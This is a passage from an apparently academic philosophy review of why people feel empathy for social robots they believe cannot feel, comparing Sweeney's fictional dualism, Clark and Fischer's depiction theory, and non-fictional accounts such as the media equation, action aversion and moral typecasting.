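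The reply creates a difficulty, because if the person pitied the robot while knowing that it felt nothing, there is less reason to expect that thinking about this fact will end her pity. Such thinking did not end Darling's pity for her Pleo. Toggling may affect what people decide more than what they feel. Experimenters could test this by asking some participants to concentrate on the mechanism while the robot whimpers and others on what it seems to want, then comparing how upset the two groups are.

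Some people cannot toggle between the machine and the character. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of research on deception, describes care residents who chose whether to treat a robot as a cat or acknowledge that it was a machine, and who kept a sense of autonomy by choosing. Other people with dementia do not know what the robot is, and may rely more heavily on its sounds and facial expressions because they do not question what lies behind them. They are mistaken, as Wiley is, rather than responding to a fiction, because they have no view of the robot as a machine to toggle back to.

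This limits the model where Sweeney would most like to use it, because PARO is her main example of a useful robot and its makers intended it for people with dementia. She could restrict the model to people who know what a robot is, since she already says her argument depends on what "humans generally" believe at present. But this would leave out many of PARO's users.

### Pity for the character and dislike of the damage

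Sweeney attributes only part of people's distress to the imagined character. Teenagers who pull the limbs off a robot really do break something, and many people dislike watching this, whatever they have imagined about the robot. By contrast, no real leg is damaged when a villain stabs James Bond in the leg, and even viewers of the film can remind themselves that the injury is fake. Sweeney compares the robot's destruction to someone smashing the windows of a house awaiting demolition. This is unpleasant to see although nobody will need the windows again, so the dislike cannot just be regret at losing something useful. In a note, she mentions the suggestion that the mere look of a harmful action can upset people.

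Most of the protests in Darling's workshop could have come from concern for either the machine or the imagined character. The woman who removed her Pleo's batteries is an exception. The toy was still as easy to smash as before, so she was not protecting the machine. Sweeney's idea of an imagined character explains her action well, but she may instead have wanted to spare herself the whimpering.

The character the colonel imagined also explains his reaction better than the damage to the machine does. Sweeney says that people abhor needless destruction, but the robot was losing its legs for a purpose. A general dislike of seeing equipment blown up seems an unlikely explanation, since damage is expected in a live-fire test.

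Sweeney says only that the character accounts for people's distress "in large part", so the second source of distress could protect her model from results that seem to contradict it. If people who had imagined no character were still upset when somebody smashed a robot, she could say that they disliked the damage. A fair test therefore needs a robot that comes to no harm, such as the one with the bent arm. Software is an even cleaner case because it has no body to damage, and *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision* (Sweeney, 2026) applies fictional dualism to conversational AI.

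### The explanatory argument

Sweeney does not set out her explanation as a list of premises, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People feel empathy for some robots when they see them apparently suffer.
2. They generally do not believe that the robots feel anything.
3. The way a robot moves, looks and sounds prompts people to imagine a character with a mental life, which becomes part of the robot in their thinking.
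4. People have strong feelings about the sufferings of characters they know to be fictional.
5. Therefore, people's empathy for a robot is largely a response to the sufferings of the character they have imagined.

Sweeney claims that the imagined character explains the empathy better than anything else does. The argument's conclusion does not follow logically from its premises, because people could imagine characters for robots and also find whimpering upsetting for an unrelated reason.

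The third premise needs the most support, and Sweeney's evidence for it is indirect. Owners name their Roombas and talk to them, which suggests that at least some owners have invented personalities for them. It is less clear that a stranger who winces at a robot's whimper has invented a personality for it. Sweeney also leaves unclear how creating a character relates to anthropomorphism. In the 2021 paper she says that anthropomorphising a robot should be understood as creating a character for it. If so, saying that people feel for a robot because they have given it a character may just be another way of saying that they feel for it because they anthropomorphise it. In the paper on indirect harms she says instead that people create the character as a result of anthropomorphism. But then anthropomorphism might produce the pity by itself, and people might add the character afterwards to explain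 what they already feel.

Sweeney does not compare her explanation of people's feelings toward robots with other accounts of their cause, such as the view that people react automatically to anything that sounds like distress. She would need to do this to show that her explanation is the best one. The writers she argues against differ mainly over what to do about the feelings. Darling and Anne Gerdes see them as a reason to restrict how people treat robots, while Joanna Bryson sees them as a reason to build robots that prompt fewer such feelings. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel want to base moral consideration on relationships. All of these writers could accept that the feelings come from an imagined character and still hold their views.

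Her explanation has some support even without that comparison. A Roomba has no face and does not cry out, so an automatic reaction to sounds of distress would not explain why people pity it when it gets stuck. To pity it, they have to think of it as trying to get somewhere, which gives it at least a rudimentary character.

### Description or recommendation

Sweeney makes both descriptive and prescriptive claims. On the prescriptive side, she quotes Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who say that how people will come to think about robots is not settled in advance and that each way of thinking has advantages and disadvantages. Her use of this quotation suggests that she does not intend her theory to be purely psychological.

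Sweeney's model can explain people's empathy only if it describes how they already respond to robots. The colonel stopped his test long before Sweeney recommended anything, so her model explains his decision only if he was already imagining a character.

Sweeney's two kinds of statement are consistent if she is describing how people's pity for robots arises and recommending how to interpret it. On this reading, people already invent characters for robots but misunderstand what they are doing. They notice that their pity feels like pity for an animal and conclude that the robot deserves similar treatment. Sweeney advises them to compare their pity with what they feel at the cinema.

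*Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) gives an example of someone speaking within a fiction. John is playing with a child, Anne, and says that a Nao robot believes an object is an apple. He means that it believes this in the story he and Anne have invented, and he does not think it really has beliefs. The words "in the story" act as an unspoken prefix to his sentence. If Sweeney is right, people who say that a robot is hurting should usually accept a similar prefix when asked what they meant. It would count against her description if most of them rejected the prefix, either because they thought the robot really was hurting or because they had only been describing its behaviour.

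Interviews alone could not settle the question, since people may not know what they imagined or may adopt whatever explanation the interviewer offers. Experimenters could also vary the character. If people felt just as much for a robot when they had no idea what it might want, or if a detailed personality made no difference to their pity, the imagined character would seem to have little effect on their response.

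Different evidence would count against the recommendation. PARO might no longer comfort people once they learned to think of it as fiction. People might be unable to keep their feelings out of decisions that matter, such as whether to rescue a robot from a fire, or they might start treating other people as fictional too, as Kusano feared. The advice would also be wrong for a robot that could feel pain. Sweeney accepts this, and says people would need to reconsider the case for robot rights if they came to think robots might be able to feel pain.

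### Authors who do not try

Sweeney's account requires the character to come from the person, but the person need not have set out to create it. It seems wrong to call the person holding the arm an author, because authors normally do something, while she does not decide to invent a creature and may wish she had not reacted at all. The best reply is that people often make things up without trying. Dreamers produce whole casts of characters and are surprised by what the characters do, and Walton allows that imagining can be involuntary.

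This explanation fits the person's later refusal to bend the arm again better than it fits the flinch, which may happen before she has imagined anything. Sweeney could concede that the flinch is a reflex.

Sweeney's examples raise a further difficulty. She sets owners' attachment aside, but her examples of character creation mostly concern owners and regular users, who name a Roomba or get to know a PARO through repeated friendly interaction. Someone who has just met the robot on the table has had no time for this, and has at most imagined that something is there and that it is in pain.

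Sweeney could say that an imagined pain is enough to make a character. Many film characters appear for only a few seconds, and audiences wince when they get hurt. But then her model barely differs from the simpler claim that people imagine the robot to be in pain. The idea of a character with wants, needs and a history is more useful for explaining how owners treat their robots over months.

### What an overlay is, and whether two people can share one

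Sweeney presents her model as a theory of the metaphysics of social robots, meaning a theory of what kind of thing they are. She says that the object and the overlay are distinct entities, but also that people who interact with a robot are interacting with "an embodied fictional character". Sven Nyholm and Coeckelbergh, whose own views she rejects, both endorsed her book *Social Robots* but described her position differently. Nyholm writes that she takes robots to be embodied fictional characters, while Coeckelbergh writes that she distinguishes robots as technological objects from their overlays. If the robot is the character, breaking the robot breaks the character, but a separate character that people project onto the robot could presumably survive the robot's destruction, as a dead pet survives in its owner's stories.

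In the paper on trust, Sweeney says that the overlay is entirely response-dependent and that individuals create it. This suggests that it exists only in each person's imagination. Suppose two people watch someone bend the robot's arm. One imagines a frightened animal, and the other imagines a sulky child making a fuss. On this view, they pity different characters, and they cannot disagree about whether the robot is frightened because each is right about the character they imagine. But people do seem to argue about such things, and each group in Geneva seems to have come together to support one shared dinosaur rather than a different one imagined by each member.

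Participants in de Graaf's study called their robot rabbits "him", "her" and "it", which fits the idea that different people imagine different characters for the same kind of robot. This is only weak evidence, because the robots were in different homes, and people also disagree about whether to call a real rabbit "he" or "it".

Walton's theory could solve this problem, because people who accept the same rules about the same prop can take part in the same fiction, even if each pictures it differently. If both onlookers accept that a whimper means pain, it is true in their shared fiction that the robot is in pain. They can still imagine the rest differently, as two readers can picture Anna Karenina's face differently. Sweeney would have to give up the claim that the overlay depends entirely on individual responses, because what is true in the fiction would depend partly on the prop and on shared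 rules. This would be a small concession, and she already says that the robot's design gives people a base to build on.

It would also help with a claim she makes later. Sweeney (2023), in *Social Robots*, holds that her model allows people to count robots as distinct persons even when the robots share a collective mind. If ten care robots run on one central computer, but each has its own name and a resident who is fond of it, then each presumably has its own overlay, so there can be ten persons. But if each individual's imagination produces a separate overlay, a single robot with two devoted residents would be two persons. With a shared fiction, the residents could agree on one character for each robot. In either case, "person" has to mean a person in the fiction, as Holmes and Watson are two people though neither exists.

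Sweeney's remarks about harm need the same qualification. In 2021 she says that people respond to the fictional character being harmed, but in the paper on indirect harms she says that nobody can harm the fiction. Both claims can be true, because the creature may be hurt in the fiction without anyone really being hurt.

### Pets with invented personalities

People also invent inner lives for animals. An owner may wrongly think that her cat despises visitors or that her dog feels guilty. In a note, Sweeney calls it an interesting question whether something like fictionalisation explains some of people's dealings with animals, but she does not pursue it. The question could cause trouble for her account, because she wants the imagined character to set robots apart from animals, and it does not do so if people's feelings for their pets are also partly feelings for invented characters.

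The best answer is that the dog has a mental life of its own, whatever its owner imagines about it. She may have imagined its guilt, but she isn't imagining its pain when someone treads on its paw and it yelps. Without the imagined character, the dog would still be an animal that can suffer, whereas the robot with the bent arm would be a sensor, a motor and a speaker. Sweeney herself says that what goes on inside a robot still matters.

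This answer is convincing, but it makes the overlay less important than the name "fictional dualism" suggests. The owner's pity for her dog and for the robot could both involve a lot of imagination. The difference between them would come from a fact about dogs and robots that nobody learns by studying pity.

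## Robots as depictions of agents

Sweeney's model attributes the character that people pity mostly to the people themselves, whereas a rival theory from Clark and Fischer (2022) gives the robot's makers a much larger part. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* argues that people treat a social robot much as they treat a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy, as an object that somebody made to depict an agent. On this theory, the robot on the table depicts a creature in pain, and the person bending its arm responds to that creature while knowing she is holding a machine. The journal published 29 commentaries on the article, many of them critical, and a reply.

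### The social artifact puzzle

Clark and Fischer start from a broader version of the puzzle about pity, which they call the social artifact puzzle. It covers everything people do with social robots that they know to be machines, such as talking and playing with them. It also raises practical questions, such as whether a robot has stopped moving because the character has fallen asleep or because the battery has died, and whether an owner whose robot loses a finger is sad because somebody is in pain or because the machine needs repairing.

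Their main example is a conversation between Smooth, an English-speaking robot that offers people drinks, and three Danish adults whom they call Arne, Beth and Carl. When Smooth said "Cheers!", Beth lifted her glass, laughed and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms and could not drink. Then she tilted her head towards Arne and spoke to him in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of a human guest. Arne looked behind the robot and talked only to his friends. Carl stood back and watched it out of the corner of his eye. A theory of how people respond to robots therefore has to explain why some people play along and others don't, how Beth could stop playing along so abruptly, and why she returned the toast even though the robot had no arms.

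### Three ways to look at a robot

Clark and Fischer define a depiction as a physical analogue of what it represents. It stands for a scene by the way it looks, sounds or feels, but viewers also need some way of interpreting it. If Alice draws a circle, Bert can't tell whether it depicts a bicycle wheel, an earring or the Earth's path round the sun without some guidance from her. The sign next to Michelangelo's *David* gives viewers this guidance, as does a robot's name or an introduction such as "here is your tutor".

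People can look at a depiction in three ways, which the theory calls scenes. A visitor to Florence can point at the same object and say "that's marble", "that's a statue" or "that's David getting ready to fight Goliath". For the robot with the bent arm, the three scenes are:

1. The base scene, which is the raw machine with its motor, elbow sensor and speaker.
2. The depiction proper, which consists of the shapes, movements and sounds that somebody meant to represent a creature, including the whimper and the recoil.
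3. The scene depicted, in which a small creature's arm hurts and it tries to get away.

Some parts of the machine represent parts of the creature it depicts. The plastic forearm is a prop for the creature's arm, and the sound from the speaker is a prop for its cry. Other parts of the machine represent nothing. Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, has hinges in its fingers and knees that people know to ignore. People also hear Asimo's voice as coming from its mouth, though it has no mouth and the sound comes from its chest.

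Sweeney's model has only the machine and the character, with no equivalent of the middle scene. Including that scene is useful because people can judge the depiction itself. Someone who remarks that the whimper sounds more like a cat than a child is judging how well the sound represents the creature, rather than describing the loudspeaker's wiring or the creature's pain.

People switch easily between thinking about the depicted creature and thinking about the machine. Suppose the robot's elbow passes the angle that usually triggers a sound, but the robot stays silent. The person handling it may wonder for a moment whether the creature has got used to her, and then pick up the robot and look for a loose wire. *On depicting social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) compares such breakdowns to an actor forgetting a line, which reminds the audience of the stage. It adds that people may favour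 one interpretation of a stalled robot one minute and another the next.

Clark and Fischer distinguish engagement, which is absorption in the depicted scene, from appreciation, which is an understanding of the depiction and how it relates to that scene. They use this distinction to explain how someone can pity the creature and disbelieve in it at the same time, which moving between scenes does not explain. Audiences at *Hamlet* do both at once, since they are horrified when Hamlet kills Polonius but know not to call an ambulance for the actor. A person who winces while saying that the robot feels nothing, which was a difficulty for Ishida's proposal, is therefore responding as audiences normally do.

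Robots differ from plays in where the depicted scene takes place. People watching Hamlet imagine themselves in medieval Denmark as invisible observers who cannot intervene. People with a puppet or a robot imagine that the character is in the room with them, and they take part in the scene. Their interactions with the character can be real. If Asimo kicks a football to a man called Ben, the ball and the kick are real even though the player is fictional.

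### Greetings, forum posts and a robot for sale

Much of the evidence for the theory concerns greetings. In one of Fischer's studies, people had to guide the robot dog AIBO along a complicated route, and AIBO began by asking how they were. Some people answered politely, but one man waited two seconds and said "Go straight." Fischer calls people who return a greeting players and the others non-players. The proportion of players was 97% among young people who met a humanoid robot called Robovie, 78% when the robot Smooth greeted people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and 40% for a robotic wheelchair.

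Clark and Fischer conclude that responses to robots cannot be entirely automatic, since people differ in their willingness to respond. This is convincing for greetings, which are easy to withhold, but less so for wincing. The man who ignored AIBO's question might still have flinched if someone had stepped on its paw and it had yelped.

The Robovie study also included interviews with 90 participants aged 9 to 15, after they had spent 15 minutes with the robot. About 60% said that it had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. The depiction theory's explanation is that the name "Robovie" can refer either to the character, who has feelings, or to the machine, which has a price. Asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% would not commit themselves, and one participant called him "half living, half not". But the answers about feelings and selling don't need this explanation. People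 sell dogs, which have feelings, so a child could consistently think that Robovie really had feelings and that a person could sell it.

Posts by AIBO owners on an online forum are better evidence. Owners wrote that AIBO got angry or sad, and one considered him part of the family. Yet 75% of the posts contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer", so these owners clearly still knew that AIBO was a machine.

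The theory has weaker support on pity. Clark and Fischer cite an experiment in which people said they pitied a Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, after watching a video of somebody choking and punching it. They argue that people pity only sentient beings, so these viewers must have pitied the dinosaur it depicts rather than the robot itself. But viewers who half believed that the toy could suffer would also report pity, and so might viewers who reacted to its movements without imagining anything.

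Bartneck (2023), in *The Dorian Gray Refutation*, complains that no experiment has yet shown Clark and Fischer's theory to do better than its rivals. He also doubts that anyone could test all of it, because it is so complex and the relations between its concepts are so vague. Clark and Fischer reply that it fits the data and explains things that other theories do not. Bartneck's complaint still seems fair, because fitting existing data is easier than predicting new results.

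### What the makers intended

Sweeney agrees with Clark and Fischer that people can feel for a robot's character without any false belief about the machine, but disagrees with them about who creates the character. Sweeney thinks the person responding to the robot creates it, using the robot's design as a base. On Clark and Fischer's depiction theory, the robot's makers create the character, and the person has to work out what they intended. Similarly, viewers can't turn *David* into whomever they like, because Michelangelo meant him to be David. People also hold the makers or owners responsible when something goes wrong. If Asimo dented Ben's car, Ben would seek damages from them, not from the character.

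It follows that people can be wrong about a robot's character. If one onlooker sees the robot on the table as a frightened animal and another sees it as a sulky child, at least one of them has misread it, unless its makers left the matter open. On Sweeney's model, neither is mistaken. Makers often leave a lot open. According to Clark and Fischer, all social robots depict odd composite beings, and people learn only gradually what these beings can do.

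Giving the makers this authority limits what the theory can explain. Mark Tilden did not build his mine-clearing robot to depict anything that suffers, so the colonel who stopped the test was not following Tilden's intention. People who pity a Roomba are presumably not following its makers' intentions either. Sweeney's model covers both cases. A defender of the depiction theory could say that people who are used to depictions sometimes see them where there are none, as they see faces in clouds, but then the pity would not depend on what anybody intended.

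If the whimper in the bent-arm example came from a badly oiled joint instead of a recording, the two theories would predict different responses. On the depiction theory, once the person learned the source of the noise, she would have no reason to treat it as a cry, because nobody meant it as one. On Sweeney's model, she might well go on imagining a creature in pain, since the noise would prompt her imagination as much as it did before. Experimenters could test this by playing everyone the same noise and varying only the explanation they give for it.

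The theories also differ over whether a character exists when nobody imagines one. Sweeney holds that it does not. Clark and Fischer allow that people can appreciate a depiction without engaging with it, as Arne did when he saw what Beth was up to but would not join in. He could have recognised that a robot depicted a hurt creature and felt nothing. But on their account, anyone who pities the creature must be engaged, and so must imagine it at least briefly. Both theories therefore require the person who lets go of the arm to imagine something, and neither has direct evidence that this happens.

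### Anthropomorphism without depiction

Some commentators think that people's tendency to see human qualities in things explains their behaviour towards robots without any appeal to depictions. Petersen and Almor, whom Clark and Fischer quote in their reply, mention drivers who beg or scold a car that won't start. Nobody built the car to depict an agent. Clark and Fischer reply that scolding a car is not a social interaction, because the car neither communicates nor coordinates with the driver. They also argue that anthropomorphism is one-sided. A driver can give his car any personality he likes, but somebody dealing with a robot has to discover the character its makers had in mind.

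This answer may work for conversation, since Beth had to know that Smooth spoke English before she could return its toast. It does not work well for pain, because the person who lets go of the robot's arm does not need to coordinate anything with the robot. Her pity may be as one-sided as the driver's scolding. If he needs no depiction to treat his car as stubborn, it is unclear why she would need one to treat the robot as hurt.

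Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson (2023), in *Trait attribution explains human–robot interactions*, argue that people attribute qualities to robots through the same mental processes they use for one another. People vary in how much humanity they see in strangers and pets, and their impressions of somebody change during a conversation. On this view, Arne's reserve and Beth's sudden change are ordinary. They concede that trait attribution may not explain why people sometimes seem to suspend disbelief knowingly, treating a robot as an agent and then as a thing.

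Clark and Fischer reply that people who attribute minds to machines are often speaking metaphorically. In one study, participants rated how far various gadgets had "a mind of their own" or experienced emotions. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get up. Clark and Fischer predict that participants would have said no if asked whether such a gadget literally had a mind. They are probably right, but their point also creates a problem for fictionalists. A person who says that the robot's arm hurts may be speaking within a fiction, but she may also be using a metaphor, which doesn't require her to imagine a creature.

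### Real agents and realistic ones

Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, think the theory describes how people might reflect on robots but not how they behave when they meet one. Visitors to a haunted house, for example, would laugh if asked whether the werewolves were real, but they scream when an actor reaches out of the dark.

Clark and Fischer answer that a real social agent has to be a living being, so a robot, like a toy dog, can be realistic but not real. They add that saying people see a robot "as" a real agent implies that it isn't one, and conclude that Eng and colleagues appear to agree with them after all.

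This reply conflates two claims that Malle and Zhao (2023) distinguish in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*: the philosophical claim that robots are depictions of agents, and the psychological claim that people conceive of them as depictions. A wooden decoy depicts a duck, but it attracts ducks only because they do not take it for a depiction. Similarly, every social robot could be a depiction even if people respond to it as something else. The distinction between real and realistic therefore supports only the philosophical claim.

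Caruana and Cross (2023), in *Autonomous social robots are real in the mind's eye of many*, offer evidence about the psychological claim. They cite studies in which people's behaviour and brain activity while interacting with a virtual agent or robot differed according to whether they believed a human was controlling it. A puppet's strings, or the ventriloquist beside a dummy, make it obvious that a person is in control. There is usually no such clue with a robot, and researchers who secretly control one rely on participants believing that it acts by itself.

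These findings weaken the comparison with puppets, but people can believe that a robot acts by itself without believing that it can feel. The person holding the arm of the robot on the table knows that the robot pulls it back without anyone controlling it, but she can still deny that the robot feels pain. Screaming in a haunted house is also compatible with the depiction theory, because Clark and Fischer accept that depictions cause real emotions. A harder test is whether people will act on those emotions.

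### Feelings that move people to act

Emotions normally dispose people to act. Fear makes them want to get away, anger makes them confront someone, and compassion makes them offer comfort. In *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots*, the philosophers Jonas Blatter and Eva Weber-Guskar observe that feelings about fiction seem to motivate people much less. If robots are depictions, people's feelings for them should be similarly weak motives.

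Clark and Fischer accept this prediction. They imagine a woman called Amy seeing a forklift truck run into Ben and severely injure his arm. She would rush to help him and call an ambulance. If the truck ran into the robot Asimo, they say, she would do neither, and would take her time telling whoever was responsible for it.

Blatter and Weber-Guskar object that this is a conjecture about Amy rather than an observation. They suspect that she might feel an urge to help Asimo, though she would probably call a technician. They cite behaviour such as people refusing to hit, switch off or destroy robots, soldiers risking their lives to save robots they worked with, and a funeral for a broken mine-disposal robot.

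If this behaviour is what it seems, it is a problem for every fictionalist account. Sweeney and Rodogno liken feelings for robots to feelings for fictional characters, and Walton's theory would make pity for a robot quasi-pity. On all three views, we should expect people not to let such feelings govern decisions with real downsides. Lamarque and Carroll call the emotion genuine, but they face the same problem, because their explanation of why cinema audiences stay in their seats should also apply to the person at the table.

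The examples are not equally strong, however. Soldiers who hold a funeral for a robot may be partly joking, and they may also be seriously marking the end of something they shared. People would not normally risk their lives as part of a game, but soldiers might do so for a bomb-disposal robot because it protects them, or because they are attached to that particular machine, as the technician in Iraq was to Scooby-Doo. Neither motive requires any thought of the robot's pain. The objection would be decisive only if people made substantial sacrifices to spare an unfamiliar robot that was of no use to them. The participants in Geneva refused to hit the Pleos, but they risked little more than some awkwardness with the organisers.

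In reply, Clark and Fischer say that an emotion is real whatever its source, and that fiction does prompt people to act, though they usually restrain themselves. Clark admits that he sometimes yells "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television. The anecdote shows that people can feel an impulse to act even when they know the events are fictional, but not that the impulse is as strong as it seems to be with robots, which was the point of the objection. Yelling at the television takes little effort, and Clark presumably does nothing more to intervene.

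The depiction theory contains a better answer to this objection, but its proponents do not develop it in their reply. People imagine a robot's character as being in the room with them, so they can help it, whereas a film audience cannot help anyone on the screen. A video game in which the player can spare or betray a character would therefore be a fairer comparison than a film. If players pass up a reward to spare a character they know is unreal, then fiction can motivate action when it gives people a chance to act.

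This answer explains actions within the game, such as giving up points, better than sacrifices outside it, such as giving up wages. Researchers could compare how much money people would want for bending the robot's arm once more with how much others would want for making a video-game character whimper in the same way. If the amounts were about equal, the objection would be much weaker. If people wanted far more to hurt the robot, something besides the fiction would have to explain the difference.

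Blatter and Weber-Guskar suggest two possible explanations, both of which they consider compatible with the depiction theory. People may distinguish the three scenes in thought but not in feeling, especially when the depiction is physically close and responds to them. They cite studies in which people showed more empathy towards physically present robots than towards simulated ones, and trusted them more than robots on a screen. Alternatively, people may react to the robot's parts. A robot's arm depicts an arm, and seeing an arm bend too far could be upsetting whether or not it belongs to a depicted agent. In either case, the emotion would resemble a perception, which does not always change when a person knows it is wrong.

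Both suggestions are plausible, but they would considerably weaken the fictionalist account. If the person's feelings do not depend on the distinction between the creature and the machine, the fiction may explain why she isn't confused when questioned, but it explains less of why she let go. If the elbow alone upsets her, she may not be imagining a creature at all. The robot would still be a depiction, but this would have little to do with her reaction.

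### Chatbots, which have no arm to bend

Chatbots could help show how much of people's response to a robot depends on its body. The philosophers Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts adopt Sweeney's fictionalism but apply it to chatbots and digital assistants. One of their examples is a chatbot that imitates how someone who has died used to talk. Its users know that the person is dead, and take comfort from talking as if the person were alive. Roberts has continued this work with papers in 2026, including one on talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds.

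Unlike Sweeney, Krueger and Roberts place much of the fiction in what people do rather than in what they consciously imagine. A bereaved user who asks the chatbot for advice, laughs at its jokes and carries on an old shared project is taking part in the make-believe, even if she never pictures her friend at a keyboard. Applied to the robot on the table, this would mean that a person could take part in the make-believe just by letting go of the arm and saying "sorry", without first imagining a frightened creature.

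That removes an implausible requirement but also makes the theory harder to test. Krueger and Roberts count a shopper saying "you're welcome" to an automated checkout as a slight case of fiction, but the shopper may be answering out of habit. If taking part in a fiction only means acting as if something were true, the fiction cannot also explain why people act that way.

Krueger and Roberts also propose that people become more emotionally invested in a chatbot the more they treat it as having a life that continues between conversations. Viewers likewise assume that Mary Poppins goes on living between her scenes, and sitcom characters seem to have been busy since the last episode. Krueger and Roberts report that when the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, disabled its erotic features, users wrote of crying and grief, and one compared the change to a partner being lobotomized.

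The proposal fits these users, for whom Replika was part of daily life, but it explains brief encounters less well. Someone who has just met the robot on the table lets go of its arm without knowing what it does the rest of the time. The Replika users were also grieving a loss of their own, which is closer to attachment than to pity for a stranger.

Text poses a problem for the depiction theory. Clark and Fischer distinguish depicting something from describing it in words. A robot that whimpers depicts pain, whereas a chatbot that writes "please stop, that hurts" describes it. The chatbot's words may prompt a reader to imagine somebody in pain, as a novel does, but she has no sound or movement to treat as a cry or a recoil. Depicted pain requires something that people can see, hear or touch, but it does not require limbs, since a voice assistant could whimper.

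A text chatbot also has no elbow to bend the wrong way and is not physically in the room, so Blatter and Weber-Guskar's two explanations for strong motives would hardly apply to it. If people gave up money to stop a stranger from tormenting a chatbot they had never used, and were sure that it felt nothing, imagination would be a better explanation than it is for the robot. If they would give up much less for the chatbot than for the robot, even after learning more about the chatbot's character, that would suggest that the whimper and the recoil matter more than any character people imagine.

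## Explanations without fiction, and what each account predicts

If the robot's whimper and recoil affect people's responses more than any character they imagine, the explanation may not need a character. Psychologists and philosophers have several explanations of why someone lets go of the robot's arm that don't assume she imagines anything. In some, she reacts before she has had time to think, and in others she believes, at least slightly, that the robot may be hurting.

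### Automatic responses to social cues

In 1996 Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed the media equation, "media = real life". By media they meant computers, robots and other devices that people communicate with, and they held that people apply the same social rules to them as to one another. "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media," they wrote, in a passage that Clark and Fischer quote. In an experiment by Nass and two colleagues, a computer taught facts to half the participants in a male voice and to the rest in a female voice. Presumably none of them thought the computer was a man or a woman, but those who had heard the male voice said afterwards that it knew more about technology than about romance, and those who had heard the female voice said the reverse.

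On this account, people respond to the robot's whimper as they do to the computer's voice. Among humans a whimper means "stop", and people have learned to respond to it so well that they do so without considering who is whimpering. The person's belief that the robot feels nothing doesn't affect her response, so the two cannot conflict.

The claim that the media equation holds for all people is too strong, since many of Fischer's participants ignored a robot's greeting. But according to Fischer's *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors*, few people refuse to respond socially at all. A weaker media equation, covering most people most of the time, would fit this.

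The equation also leaves open why people respond socially to something they know is a machine. Nass and his colleagues thought people did so mindlessly, carrying over habits from human company. Fischer doubts that a mistake is involved, because much emotional expression among humans is itself conventional. In her example, a listener says "mm" with a falling tone to show that they have heard enough about a topic, and this works without anyone having to think about it. A whimper could likewise be a conventional signal to stop, and letting go would be the normal reply. This explains why someone lets go and says "sorry" better than it explains pity, since people can follow a convention without feeling anything. Darling's discomfort while her friend dangled the Pleo seems to need another explanation.

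### Aversion to harmful-looking actions

Some people may recoil from what they are doing, regardless of what happens to the robot. The psychologist Fiery Cushman and his co-authors asked participants to perform pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun in an experimenter's face, after telling them that it was harmless. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress, more than when people watched somebody else do the same or made equally strenuous nonviolent movements. The researchers concluded that people are averse to harmful actions as such, and not only to the suffering these cause.

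This would explain why the woman in Geneva who agreed to hit another group's Pleo with a hammer stopped in mid-swing. It does not explain the colonel in Arizona, who was only watching. It also does not fit the robot with the bent arm very well, because bending a jointed arm, unlike swinging a hammer, looks harmless until the robot whimpers. A defender could say that the whimper makes the movement look harmful, but then the account relies on a response to distress signals, as the media equation does. Experimenters could separate the two accounts by silencing the robot. If people found a silent Pleo just as hard to hit as a whimpering one, that would favour action aversion.

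### Moral typecasting

According to moral typecasting theory, seeing someone hurt a thing can lead people to infer that it can suffer. People usually assume the reverse order, in which they first notice that something can suffer and then object when someone hurts it. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, explain that the theory pairs a moral agent, who does something good or bad, with a moral patient, who receives it. Agents need the capacity to plan and act, while patients need the capacity to feel, which psychologists call experience. When people see somebody acting as a moral agent, they look for a patient and credit whatever fills that role with more feeling.

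Ward and colleagues found this pattern when they asked people to read about a patient in a vegetative state. Readers attributed more mind to a patient whom someone had deliberately harmed. The researchers called this the harm-made mind, and found it for a complex social robot too. On this account, an onlooker sees a man twisting the robot's arm on purpose, takes him for a wrongdoer, and so begins to see the robot as a victim.

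The typecasting and make-believe accounts make different predictions about accidents. In a game where whimpering means pain, a robot whose arm has caught in a drawer is in as much pain as one whose arm somebody has twisted. The typecasting account predicts that people will credit the robot with less feeling after an accident, because there is no wrongdoer. It also counts someone who receives help as a moral patient, so stroking the robot's elbow to make it feel better could make it seem more capable of feeling.

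Typecasting alone doesn't explain why people flinch when a robot is mistreated. It concerns how much mind people attribute to the robot, so one must also assume that attributing more mind makes them more upset. Typecasting also predicts that people will attribute more feeling to a mistreated robot, but not how much. They could credit it with slightly more feeling than an untouched robot and still say that it feels very little.

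Other research suggests that harming something can lead people to see less mind in it. People who eat meat, for example, tend to play down animals' capacity to suffer, and in one experiment they thought kangaroos less able to suffer if the researchers had labelled them food animals. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, found a similar effect with imaginary robots that perfectly resembled humans. People were more likely to deny that these robots could comprehend being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them, when the researchers described the robots as working in hazardous places.

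The findings may be compatible, because someone who benefits from harm has a reason to play down the victim's feelings, while an onlooker does not. Tilden's delight as his robot lost its legs fits this explanation. The colonel's reaction fits less well, since the Army also stood to gain from a machine that cleared mines.

### A fast impression and a slower correction

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. The philosophers Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols apply this distinction to judgements about minds in their agency model. As Sytsma describes the model in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, the fast process classes something as an agent if it has a face, reacts to what happens around it, or moves in a distinctive way. This classification inclines people to ascribe all sorts of mental states to it, including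 pain. The slow process draws on everything else they know, and can block the inclination before they act on it or put it into words. Nichols and Arico (2014), in *You, Robot*, argue that people judge minds in general this way, so judgements about robots need no special theory.

The person at the table would then have a quick impression that the robot is hurt, followed by the thought that robots cannot feel. She lets go because of the impression and answers "no" because of the thought. Like the fictionalist accounts, this explains how she can do both without being confused, but it doesn't involve a character or a game. Her impression is the start of an ordinary belief, which she then rejects.

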